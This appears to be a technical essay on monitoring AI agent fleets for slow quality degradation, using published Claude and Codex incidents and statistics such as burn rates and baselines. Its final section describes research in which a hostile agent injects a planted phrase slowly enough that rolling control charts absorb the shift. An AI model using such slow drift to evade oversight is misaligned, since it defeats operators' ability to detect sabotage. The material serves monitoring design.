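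| Measure | Healthy | 0.8% take 120 seconds | 0.8% take 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| p95 | 12.0 s | 12.7 s | 12.7 s |
| p99 | 18.9 s | 27.3 s | 27.3 s |
| Average | 5.0 s | 5.9 s | 9.8 s |
| Requests over 60 seconds | 0 | 8 | 8 |

When eight requests move to the slow end, the request that used to rank about 958th becomes the 950th fastest and sets the p95. It is only slightly slower than the request it replaces, and the p95 stays the same however slow the eight become. At this volume, p95 varies by about half a second from day to day, so a rise of 0.7 seconds is easy to overlook. More requests would reduce the noise, but an alert set at 15 seconds would not fire even if the eight requests took an hour each.

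The average responds better here, but it can also hide slow requests. In Google's example, a service with an average latency of 100 milliseconds might still take 5 seconds on 1% of requests. Google recommends counting the requests in each latency range. In the table, the count above 60 seconds is the clearest signal because it rises from none to eight. An operator can do the same for context length by counting the sessions above 150,000 tokens.

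### Error budgets and burn rates

Google's site reliability engineers, who run its production services, base many of their alerts on an error budget. The operator sets a service level objective (SLO), for example that 99.9% of sessions succeed over 30 days. The error budget is the number of failures this target allows. Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* defines it as (1 − SLO) multiplied by the number of events in the period. The example fleet handles 300,000 sessions in 30 days, so its budget is 300 failed sessions.

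The burn rate is the observed error rate divided by the rate the SLO allows. At a burn rate of 1, the error rate stays at 0.1% and uses up the budget in 30 days. At a burn rate of 10, the budget lasts three days.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains why simpler rules fail. An alert that fires whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1% could go off 144 times a day while the service still meets its SLO. A single alert set at a burn rate of 36 misses a burn rate of 35, which exhausts the error budget in 20.5 hours. If errors must last ten minutes before an alert fires, a service can fail completely for five minutes out of every ten without triggering it.

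Google therefore combines several burn rates. A page is a message that interrupts an engineer at any hour, and a ticket is a task for the next working day.

| Error rate with a 99.9% SLO | Measured over | Share of budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44% (burn rate 14.4) | 1 hour | 2% | Page |
| 0.6% (burn rate 6) | 6 hours | 5% | Page |
| 0.3% (burn rate 3) | 24 hours | 10% | Ticket |
| 0.1% (burn rate 1) | 3 days | 10% | Ticket |

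Each rule also requires a high error rate over a window one-twelfth as long, so that the alert stops soon after the errors do. The three-day rule is the most sensitive to slow changes, but some tools don't support it. Google Cloud's monitoring product, for example, doesn't allow burn-rate alerts over more than 24 hours.

Suppose the share of failed sessions rises from 0.05% to a steady 0.09%. Monthly failures across the fleet increase by 80%, from 150 to 270. But the burn rate is only 0.9, so the failures never exhaust the budget or trigger even the ticket. By the formula above, about five days of fleet data would be enough to detect this increase. The burn-rate rules miss it because they compare errors with the target rather than with the previous error rate.

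Alert thresholds are intentionally set to tolerate small deviations. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that extreme reliability is expensive and slows the release of new features, while users rarely notice it because less reliable parts, such as mobile networks, dominate their experience. A service that stays within its error budget is good enough by definition. But in an agent, a small deviation may be the first sign of a fault that is still growing.

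Burn-rate rules also work poorly for the retry rate. If the operator treats a retry as an error and allows it in 10% of sessions, the healthy fleet already has a burn rate of 1. Even if every session needed a retry, the burn rate would be only 10, too low to trigger the one-hour page. Google notes the same problem for any service with a 90% target.

In small deployments, by contrast, one failure can trigger an alert. In Google's example of a service with ten requests an hour, a single failure uses up 13.9% of the monthly error budget and pages an engineer at once. Google suggests adding artificial requests, setting a lower reliability target or combining small services into one group. Combining them makes the error rate steadier, but a fault in any one service then changes the rate less.

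### The case for high thresholds

People stop responding properly when alerts are too frequent. Google describes how this happened to the team behind Bigtable, its internal database service. The slowest 5% of requests were often slow enough to push average performance past its target, which set off large numbers of emails and pages. The engineers spent so long sorting through them that they often missed the problems that affected users. They turned off the email alerts and temporarily loosened the target, basing it on the 75th percentile of latency. This gave them time to fix the underlying faults.

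In *My Philosophy on Alerting*, former Google engineer Rob Ewaschuk writes that he can react to a page with urgency only a few times a day, and he calls an alert "broken" if it is right less than half the time. By this standard, even a limit of 3 standard errors is too low for the example fleet. If every two months brings one real degradation that causes one alert, it also brings five false alarms, so only one alert in six is right. A limit of 3.5 standard errors reduces false alarms to one every 72 days, but a given check then catches the one-point rise only about once in eleven months.

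Security teams have had similar trouble. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, write that analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They expect people who review alerts about agents to have the same problem, made harder because judging an agent's decision often takes specialist knowledge. They also cite a burnout rate of 71% among security analysts, but that doesn't show that alerts were the cause. The case for high thresholds rests mainly on accounts from experienced engineers, which are consistent and plausible but don't show how many false alarms a team can tolerate before its response gets worse.

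Ewaschuk also advises operators to measure errors from the client's side, after retries, because that is what users experience. This prevents pages about errors that retries have already fixed, but it also removes the early evidence that retries provide. He makes an exception for known causes too small to stand out from the noise. If a service succeeds 99.99% of the time, a fault that breaks 0.001% of requests won't show in the overall error rate, so he suggests an alert on the cause itself. Google also recommends internal measurements for finding failures that retries mask.

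### Sending slow signals to a review queue

Operators usually keep high thresholds for pages and send weaker signals to a queue that someone reads during working hours. The queue can have a lower threshold because its false alarms don't wake anyone. At 2 standard errors, the healthy fleet produces nearly ten false alarms a week, or about five hours of work if each takes half an hour to check.

AWS recommends sending unusual changes in an agent's performance to an automated investigation, unusual changes in its behavior to a human reviewer, and possible security problems straight to the people responsible. Srikumar and Nguyen propose matching monitoring to risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications is monitored more than one that summarizes meetings. Neither source reports results from a system of this kind.

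A queue works only if someone has the time and the duty to read it. Ewaschuk warns that tickets can sit unseen for weeks, and that teams learn to ignore mailing lists full of alerts. He recommends tracking every alert until someone closes it, and assigning a person to go through the daily report.

Even in a well-run queue, reviewers can miss drift if they judge each alert separately. After the change in the example fleet, a limit of 2 standard errors produces about six alerts a day, up from 1.4. A reviewer might open one, see a retry rate of perhaps 13% yesterday, 11% today and no failed tasks, and reasonably close it as noise. Ewaschuk considers repeated findings of "nothing was wrong" a strong sign that a team should remove or demote a paging rule. A team that applied the same advice to its queue could delete the checks that were detecting the change.

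## Slow degradations of Claude and Codex in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of periods when their products got worse for weeks without setting off an alarm. Two concern Claude, one covering August and September 2025 and the other March and April 2026. The third concerns Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in September and October 2025. In all three cases, users complained before the company's own checks found anything. The vendors wrote these accounts themselves, and only about degradations that drew public attention, so they don't show how common such problems are. But they include dates and sometimes the share of traffic affected, which makes it possible to ask what an operator could have noticed earlier.

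### Claude, August and September 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending 0.8% of the requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for a future context window of one million tokens, and ordinary short requests got worse answers from them. Two more bugs followed three weeks later. Anthropic gives these dates:

| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Models | Fix or rollback |
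|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Short requests went to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | 25–26 August | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

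On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made the misrouting much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. That was twenty times the share in early August, so by the dilution formula, detecting the fault would have taken 1/400 as many sessions. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' clouds, where it peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

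Some users were affected much more than these averages suggest because the routing was "sticky". Once a server had answered a request, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go to the same server. Suppose a fleet runs 10,000 sessions a day with 30 model calls each, and 0.8% of all calls are misrouted. If the router picked a server independently for each call, 1 − 0.992^30, or about 21%, of sessions would include a misrouted call, and most of those would include only one. If routing were perfectly sticky, only 80 sessions would be affected, but all 30 calls in each would be misrouted. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these two cases.

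The average over all requests is the same with or without sticky routing, but the complaints are very different. With sticky routing, a few users find the product badly broken while almost everyone else sees nothing unusual. Anthropic describes such reports, which seemed confusing and contradictory to its engineers.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and tries them on a small group of users first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the bugs. One is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them, just as a retry can hide a failed tool call. Another is that the company relied too much on noisy evaluations. For example, if a model normally solves 80% of the tasks in a 500-task evaluation, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. If misrouting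 affected 0.8% of the tasks and halved the success rate on those, the score would fall by only 0.3 points, too little to notice.

An evaluation also has to pass through the faulty part of the system to detect the fault. Anthropic plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and gives the routing error as an example of what they should catch.

The token selection bug was hard to reproduce even when engineers were looking for it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks from the most likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find those tokens, but it returned completely wrong results for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware processes together). A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem hid this bug until August, when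 engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then came and went depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users started reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. Some may well have been just that, since the only bug active at the time affected less than 1% of requests. The company opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug, because complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to load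 balancing, which looked like routine maintenance.

### Codex, September and October 2025

OpenAI launched a new model for Codex, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. Around that time, more and more users complained in public that Codex was performing worse. Neither the company's main product metrics nor its employees' own use of Codex gave any immediate sign of a problem. OpenAI still assigned a group of engineers to spend a week doing nothing but proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports on behalf of the Codex team that they found no single large cause of a steady decline. They found several smaller problems:

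| Finding | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More sessions used compaction | Usage data; evaluations got worse with each further compaction in a session | Better handling of repeated summaries, and a warning to users |
| The model retried tasks with longer timeouts | A few sessions that users had reported | Work on how models handle long-running processes |
| Some older hardware gave slightly worse results | Evaluations on each type of hardware, with some support from a model of user retention | OpenAI removed the hardware |
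| A sampling bug made answers switch language mid-sentence | User reports, then a bug in the code; under 0.25% of sessions | A fix |
| After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted and recreated the file | User reports | Limits on risky sequences of edits |

An operator tracking only session length would have missed the growing use of compaction. The number of tokens per session held fairly steady for several weeks, but the share of sessions that used compaction grew over time. When Codex compacted a long session more than once, it could summarize its own earlier summary, and it could not recover any detail missing from the first one.

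Users said that tasks took much longer than expected, while OpenAI's latency monitoring showed no clear regression and even some improvement. Tibo doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the timeouts could explain it. If a command hangs and the agent tries it with limits of 30, 60 and 120 seconds, the user waits three and a half minutes, but each model call in between takes its usual few seconds. A monitor that times only the calls to OpenAI's servers would show nothing wrong.

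The retention analysis came closest to OpenAI combining many weak signals. Its engineers trained models to relate hourly user retention (whether people keep using Codex) to features of their requests, including the AI model, the version of Codex, the operating system, the time of day, the server cluster, the hardware and the user's subscription plan. It matters that the models consider these features together, because the features are related. If older machines handled more requests late at night, when people stop work anyway, the machines would appear to drive users away. A model that includes the time of day can compare old and new hardware at the same hour.

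Retention can reflect problems nobody thought to measure, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a holiday or a competitor's launch. With so many features, some hardware will look bad by chance, so the separate evaluations on each hardware type were important. Tibo does not report the size of the effect or the accuracy of the models, and says only that the models gave "some support" to the hardware finding.

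OpenAI also updated its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. With this and other tools, the team went through more than 100 reports a day. It moved all employees to the same setup as outside users. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off for some users, leaving fewer combinations to investigate.

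The team ruled out many suspected causes. It found two extra newline characters around the tool descriptions sent to the model but concluded that they did not affect performance. In evaluations, it also found no problems with the web search feature or the previous two months of prompt changes. Version 0.45 used about 10% fewer tokens than before and did equally well on a number of evaluations, so a drop in token use after that release would have been harmless drift.

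Tibo doesn't estimate how much each problem contributed to the complaints. Users were also connecting more external tools to Codex, and OpenAI's evaluations favored simpler setups. The conclusion that many small changes added up is plausible, but the engineers reached it mainly because they could not find one big change.

### A slowdown in Codex that lasted until January 2026

*Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch, 2026) describes another fault, a severe slowdown that Fitch traced to a security measure OpenAI added on 30 September 2025 and released the next day in version 0.43.0.

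When Codex runs a command, such as a Python script, it starts a separate program, which normally inherits the user's environment variables. These are settings that specify, for example, where to find software libraries. The security measure deleted some of these settings as Codex started. On machines that relied on them, programs could no longer find their fast mathematics libraries or graphics-chip software, so they used slow substitutes and gave no error message. Fitch timed one calculation at 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, a factor of 11.3. He also claims slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics chips, but gives no timings for those.

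The Codex repository confirms the main points. In its release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI mentions slowdowns of "10x+" and thanks Fitch for his investigation. OpenAI wrote in the description of its fix that engineers had added the measure as a general precaution, with no known security problem in mind. By Fitch's dates, he reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the faulty release, and OpenAI merged the fix a day later. Nobody has published the share of users affected.

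Fitch also claims that OpenAI's investigators looked for this fault for weeks and gave up, and that it was the main obstacle to getting Codex to control other agents. The repository pages confirm neither claim, and part of his account is addressed to recruiters. The October investigation was about a general decline in Codex, and its report doesn't mention this slowdown.

That investigation included evaluations of every version from 0.40 onward, so it covered the first faulty release. It most likely missed the problem because the test machines didn't depend on the deleted settings, so running more evaluations on the same machines would not have helped.

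Fitch points out that logging and profiling tools couldn't observe the deletion because it happened before those tools started. They could still have recorded its effect on tool execution time, such as a command taking eleven times as long. But execution times vary enormously between users and tasks. To notice the change, someone would have had to compare similar commands on similar machines before and after the release, or the same command inside and outside Codex, as Fitch did.

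### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. These changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

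| Change | In effect | Purpose | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, lower token use | Less capable work on hard tasks |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned to an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | Through a bug, forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Instruction to write very briefly | 16 to 20 April | Fewer words from the new Opus 4.7 model | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

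The first two changes applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also applied to Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions each one affected. Because the changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort on purpose. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most stayed on the default. Anthropic restored high effort after more customers objected.

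The second change contained a real bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so that the model can see why it made each edit. The failure developed in several steps:

1. A user left a session for more than an hour, by which time the cached copy of its text had expired.
2. When the user returned, Claude Code deleted the older reasoning, as intended, and kept only the latest block.
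3. Because of the bug, it then did the same on every later turn.
4. The model went on working but lost track of why it had chosen its course.
5. The repeated deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step disappeared. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code with access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but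 Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was a prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in the final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop.

A small drop like this takes many runs to detect. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a public tracker that runs Claude Code on a set of programming tasks every day. The tracker's creators cite Anthropic's 2025 report as their motivation. Suppose such a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the agent normally solves half of them. With an alert limit of 3 standard errors, the tracker would need about 4,100 runs, or 82 days, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop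 of three percentage points, but the instruction was in use for only four days.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation or reproduce the problems. Fortune (2026) reports that several power users said they had canceled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic later said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made it possible to find the faults.

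Agents that work without supervision have no user to complain about poor quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who said that people notice poor quality when they work with the agent directly, but an automated pipeline can carry an error through three more tasks before anyone sees it.

### Laurenzo's analysis of session logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026), she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. The analysis she filed on GitHub covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April 2026. The developer benvanik presents the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026)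 and describes the data as his own. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis from the logs.

The analysis measures how the agent worked, using records that Claude Code had saved on the users' own machines:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
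| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

These changes are large, and they all suggest degradation. An agent that edits a file without reading it is more likely to break the surrounding code, and a user who keeps interrupting presumably sees something wrong. Ordinary telemetry doesn't count any of these events as errors.

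The text's explanation for the fall in quality is reduced reasoning. In early March, Claude Code stopped storing the model's reasoning in readable form, which, according to the text, coincided with the fall. The text's estimate of the amount of reasoning is based on the length of a signature attached to each block. In the 7,146 blocks where the reasoning was still readable, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, typical reasoning was already 67% shorter by late February.

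Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, disputed the first part, writing that the setting in question only hides reasoning from the user and doesn't change how much the model does. But he confirmed two changes that would have affected reasoning depth. Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons, with the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and lowered the default effort in early March. He defended both as improvements for most users, but Anthropic later reversed the second and called it the wrong tradeoff.

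InfoQ finds that the symptoms in Laurenzo's analysis closely match the three causes that Anthropic identified, but the dates fit less well. The agent read 6.3 files per edit in the week of 2 February, 3.2 in the week of 23 February and 1.6 in the week of 30 March. Anthropic made the first of its three changes on 4 March, so most of the decline came before any of the confirmed causes. The launch of a new model with adaptive thinking fits the timing better, but Anthropic doesn't list it as a fault.

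The team's own work also changed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March, he ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341, which the text attributes partly to the expansion and partly to wasted work. New projects may need a different balance of reading and editing. The healthy baseline is also small. The published percentages imply about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the worst period. Those samples would be more than enough to rule out chance if the edits were independent, but edits from a few sessions on the same code are not independent.

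The team wrote a script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and forced the agent to keep working. It triggered 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and never before that. This figure deserves less weight than it received, because the team wrote the script after the agent had started to behave this way, and the earlier zero may only mean that the script wasn't running yet. The published counts are also inconsistent, adding up to 149 by category and 176 by date.

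The analysis is good evidence that the agent behaved differently for this team, but much weaker evidence about the cause or about other users. Rerunning the same tasks on the same code at both high and medium effort settings could have removed some of the doubt.

### The signals that were available

The cases differ in how long they lasted and how the engineers found the cause:

| Case | Duration | Share affected | What the company's checks showed | What led to the cause |
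|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouting | 30 days to the fix | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Evaluations missed it | Growing complaints, then an investigation |
| Codex, several small problems | About six weeks from launch to report | Under 0.25% of sessions for the sampling bug, otherwise unknown | Product metrics and latency looked normal | Reports linked to hardware, evaluations, retention models |
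| Codex, deleted settings | 99 days to the diagnosis | Unknown | Evaluations across versions missed it | An outside developer's comparison inside and outside Codex |
| Claude Code, three changes | 34, 15 and 4 days | Unpublished | Evaluations and internal use didn't reproduce the problems | User examples, debugging, removal of prompt lines |

Users complained early in these cases, but they also complain when no change has been shown. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse in 2023, and that OpenAI denied having made significant changes. Complaint counts therefore need a baseline, like any other signal. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that the 2026 complaints about Claude Code reflected real problems, but this was clear only after Anthropic had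 found the causes.

The companies' data probably contained more specific signals. None of the reports includes the daily figures or tests whether adding them up would have triggered an earlier alarm, so any claim that aggregation would have detected the faults sooner is an inference, much better supported for some faults than for others.

Counting works best for events that should almost never happen, such as a short request reaching a server meant for long contexts. If Anthropic recorded each request's length and server group, it could have counted these mismatches directly instead of having to detect a small fall in average quality. At 0.8% of requests, they would have stood out immediately against a normal level near zero. The same applies to Thai characters in answers to English questions, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The Codex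 sampling bug's 0.25% of sessions would be about 25 a day in the example fleet, or roughly one on each dashboard. A fleet-wide count would show all 25 with the same unexplained change of language, which would be harder to dismiss than a single strange answer.

The caching bug in Claude Code should also have been clearly visible in cached-token counts. The first request after a long break was expected to miss the cache, but the next few should have found most of their text there. In affected sessions, they kept missing. Even a customer could have compared the counts for sessions with and without a long break. At the prices benvanik lists, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth as much as processing it as new input, so the repeated misses would also have raised the cost per session.

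In Codex, the use of compaction grew measurably, but this alone didn't show harm, since users might simply have liked the feature. The evaluations showed that accuracy fell with repeated compaction. An alarm on this growth could have prompted engineers to run those evaluations earlier.

Degradation is hardest to detect when it comes from a deliberate change. When Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort, responses became faster and used fewer tokens, which looked like success. Any sign of harm would have had to come from measures such as reads per edit or user interruptions, and the available figures for those come from one team whose workload was changing. Laurenzo's analysis includes a proposal that Anthropic monitor how often people type corrections such as "no, keep going" across all users. One team's change of projects would have little effect on that rate, but a new release that attracts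 users with harder tasks could raise it just as a worse agent would.

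## Making sessions and deployments comparable before pooling them

Laurenzo's analysis measured behavior that changed partly because the team had taken on different work. In the example fleet, an unnoticed fault raised the retry rate from 10% to 11%, but a change in the tasks users bring can produce the same rise even when the agent works as well as before.

### When the mix of sessions changes

Suppose that short sessions have a retry rate of 5% and long ones 20%. The overall rate depends on how many sessions of each kind there are:

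| Situation | Short sessions | Long sessions | Share of long sessions | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | 20% | One third | 10% |
| Same agent, more long sessions | 5% | 20% | 40% | 11% |
| Worse agent, fewer long sessions | 6% | 22% | 25% | 10% |

In the second row, neither group changed, but the overall rate rose by one point. In the third, both groups got worse and the overall rate stayed the same.

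Adding more data doesn't correct for a change in the mix. Pooling all 20 deployments reduces the standard error from 1.34 points to 0.30, so a one-point rise becomes 3.3 standard errors. If that rise comes from the mix, the pooled chart will raise a very convincing alarm about a harmless change.

Long sessions have more retries mainly because they contain more tool calls. If 1% of calls need a retry, about 5% of 5-call sessions will include at least one, compared with about 20% of 22-call sessions. Counting retries per 1,000 tool calls would remove this difference and is a useful second measure, but it would not show that an agent had started making twice as many calls for the same task.

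### Comparing within groups

The simplest remedy is to track each group separately. An operator who wants a single number can weight today's group rates by a fixed mix:

R = Σ w_g × r_g

Here r_g is today's retry rate in group *g*, and w_g is that group's share of sessions in the baseline period. Statisticians call this direct standardization. For the second row of the table, R is (2/3) × 5% + (1/3) × 20% = 10%, so the false increase disappears. For the third row, R is 11.3%, so the decline becomes visible.

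The reweighted rate becomes noisy when an important group shrinks. With 500 sessions a day in the baseline mix, the rate has a standard error of 1.3 points. If long sessions fall to 5% of traffic, just 25 sessions receive a third of the weight, and the standard error more than doubles to 2.75 points.

Expected counts avoid this problem. The operator multiplies the number of sessions in each group by that group's baseline rate, adds the results, and compares the total with the observed count. On a day with 300 short and 200 long sessions, the expected count is 15 + 40 = 55 sessions with a retry, so observing 55 is no cause for concern. The method also makes deployments comparable. Five more sessions with a retry than expected means the same thing in a deployment with a normal retry rate of 4% as in one with a rate of 18%, though the excess is harder to distinguish from noise in the second.

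Retry rates can depend on much more than session length. Xie (2026) suggests in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that calibration may have to account for the user population, retrieval source, model version and type of deployment. This is a statistician's argument in a discussion article, which doesn't report an experiment to support it. An operator can't group sessions by every factor, because the groups would become too small. Four task types, three models and five server pools make 60 groups, which leaves about eight sessions a day in each group of a single deployment.

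### When the correction removes the signal

Correcting for session length can hide degradation, because the agent influences how long sessions last. Suppose a new release makes the agent reopen files it has already finished. As a result, 667 of the fleet's 10,000 daily sessions change from short to long and take on the retry rate of long sessions. The share of long sessions rises from one third to 40%, and the overall retry rate rises from 10% to 11%.

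These figures are the same as in the harmless case, so reweighting again gives 10%, but this time it hides a real decline. The group rates and shares alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Operators should therefore group sessions by facts fixed before the agent starts work, such as the customer, the length of the first prompt, or a task type judged from the first request. The number of steps, context length and compactions result partly from the agent's own work, so operators should treat them as signals of degradation. The first request can also depend on the agent's past performance, because users who lose confidence in an agent may stop giving it hard tasks, which makes the mix of tasks easier just as the agent gets worse.

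It also helps to chart the mix of session lengths. In one deployment with 500 sessions a day, a rise in the share of long sessions from a third to 40% is 3.2 standard errors, compared with 0.75 for the rise in the retry rate. The operator will notice the shift within a day or two and can then look for the reason. If prompts of the same type and length lead to longer sessions than before, the cause is more likely to be the agent or its tools than the users.

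### How a rolling baseline absorbs drift

Each of these corrections needs baseline rates, and the operator has to decide how old those rates may be. A fixed baseline comes from one healthy period, while a rolling baseline comes from the most recent days, such as the last 28. The table shows how many percentage points the fleet's retry rate is above each baseline in two cases, when it jumps from 10% to 11% overnight and when it climbs from 10% to 11% by 0.01 points a day.

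| Days since the change began | Jump, fixed baseline | Jump, rolling baseline | Climb, fixed baseline | Climb, rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 28 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

After the jump, each new day replaces a healthy day in the window, so the rolling baseline reaches 11% after 28 days. During the climb, the rolling baseline lags by about two weeks. The gap between each day's value and the baseline settles at the daily increase multiplied by (28 + 1)/2, or 0.145 points, which is half a standard error even for the whole fleet. The gap would stay that size if the climb continued to 20%.

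An operator can slow the absorption by ending the baseline window well before the present. If the 28-day window ends eight weeks before the present, the same climb eventually produces a difference of 0.7 points, or 2.4 standard errors for the fleet. But the baseline then takes 12 weeks instead of four to fully reflect a change that the operator wanted.

If a new search tool raises the retry rate by one harmless point, a fleet chart with a fixed baseline stays 3.3 standard errors too high until someone resets the baseline. Resetting it after every reviewed release corrects this but can also hide drift. Ten releases that each add 0.2 points will probably all pass review, and together they add two points. The operator should keep the oldest healthy baseline and compare new releases with both it and the latest one.

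### Agents that are supposed to change

Rolling baselines are most attractive for agents that learn, because their normal behavior changes. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this case in simulations in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. A control chart plots a measurement over time and signals an alarm when the measurement leaves a band around its average, typically three standard deviations on either side.

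Their main simulation had five agents, running on GPT-4o mini, that answered 50 questions from memory and asked each other for answers. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. Agents that kept their first answers soon fell to chance accuracy on those ten, about 20%. Agents that updated their memories did much better, so drift in this simulation was a sign that the agents were working well.

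To monitor the group, the researchers converted the agents' answers into vectors, measured how much the vectors differed between time steps, and reduced the differences to one number per step. A chart whose fixed limits came from steps 100 to 300 soon raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. A chart with a rolling window of 200 steps raised few alarms.

At step 400, one of the five agents turned hostile and began answering the others with a planted phrase, eventually in 75% of cases. The rolling chart raised several alarms in a row when the agent reached that rate within 10 steps. When the increase took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved along with the measurement, which stayed largely within them. In the slower attack, the other agents' accuracy fell slowly and settled at a lower level than after the sudden one.

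Helm and colleagues also prove that this absorption is unavoidable under simple assumptions. If a shift of size δ happens at once and the window has length *w*, then after *k* steps the remaining signal is about

(1 − k/w) × δ/σ,

where σ is the normal noise. Once *k* reaches *w*, an alarm is no more likely than it was before the shift. The formula is too optimistic for the steps in between, because it treats the estimated noise as constant. Halfway through the window, half the values are old and half are new, and this spread makes the estimate larger. For the jump in the example fleet, the estimated noise would rise from 0.30 to 0.58 points after 14 days. The remaining signal would be 0.9 standard deviations, where the formula gives 1.7. A rolling chart thus has its best chance of catching a jump on the first day.

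Adding up deviations from a moving baseline doesn't remove the problem. The shift adds to the running total only while it is entering the baseline window, and a slow enough shift adds almost nothing.

The paper concludes that fixed charts raise alarms about legitimate learning while rolling charts miss slow sabotage, and it conjectures, without proof, that no monitor can avoid both faults. It also claims that fixed charts detect sabotage, but they reliably detect only shifts that are large enough relative to their limits. In a single deployment of the example fleet, where the retry rate rises by 0.75 standard errors, a fixed chart with a limit of 3 would rarely catch the change.

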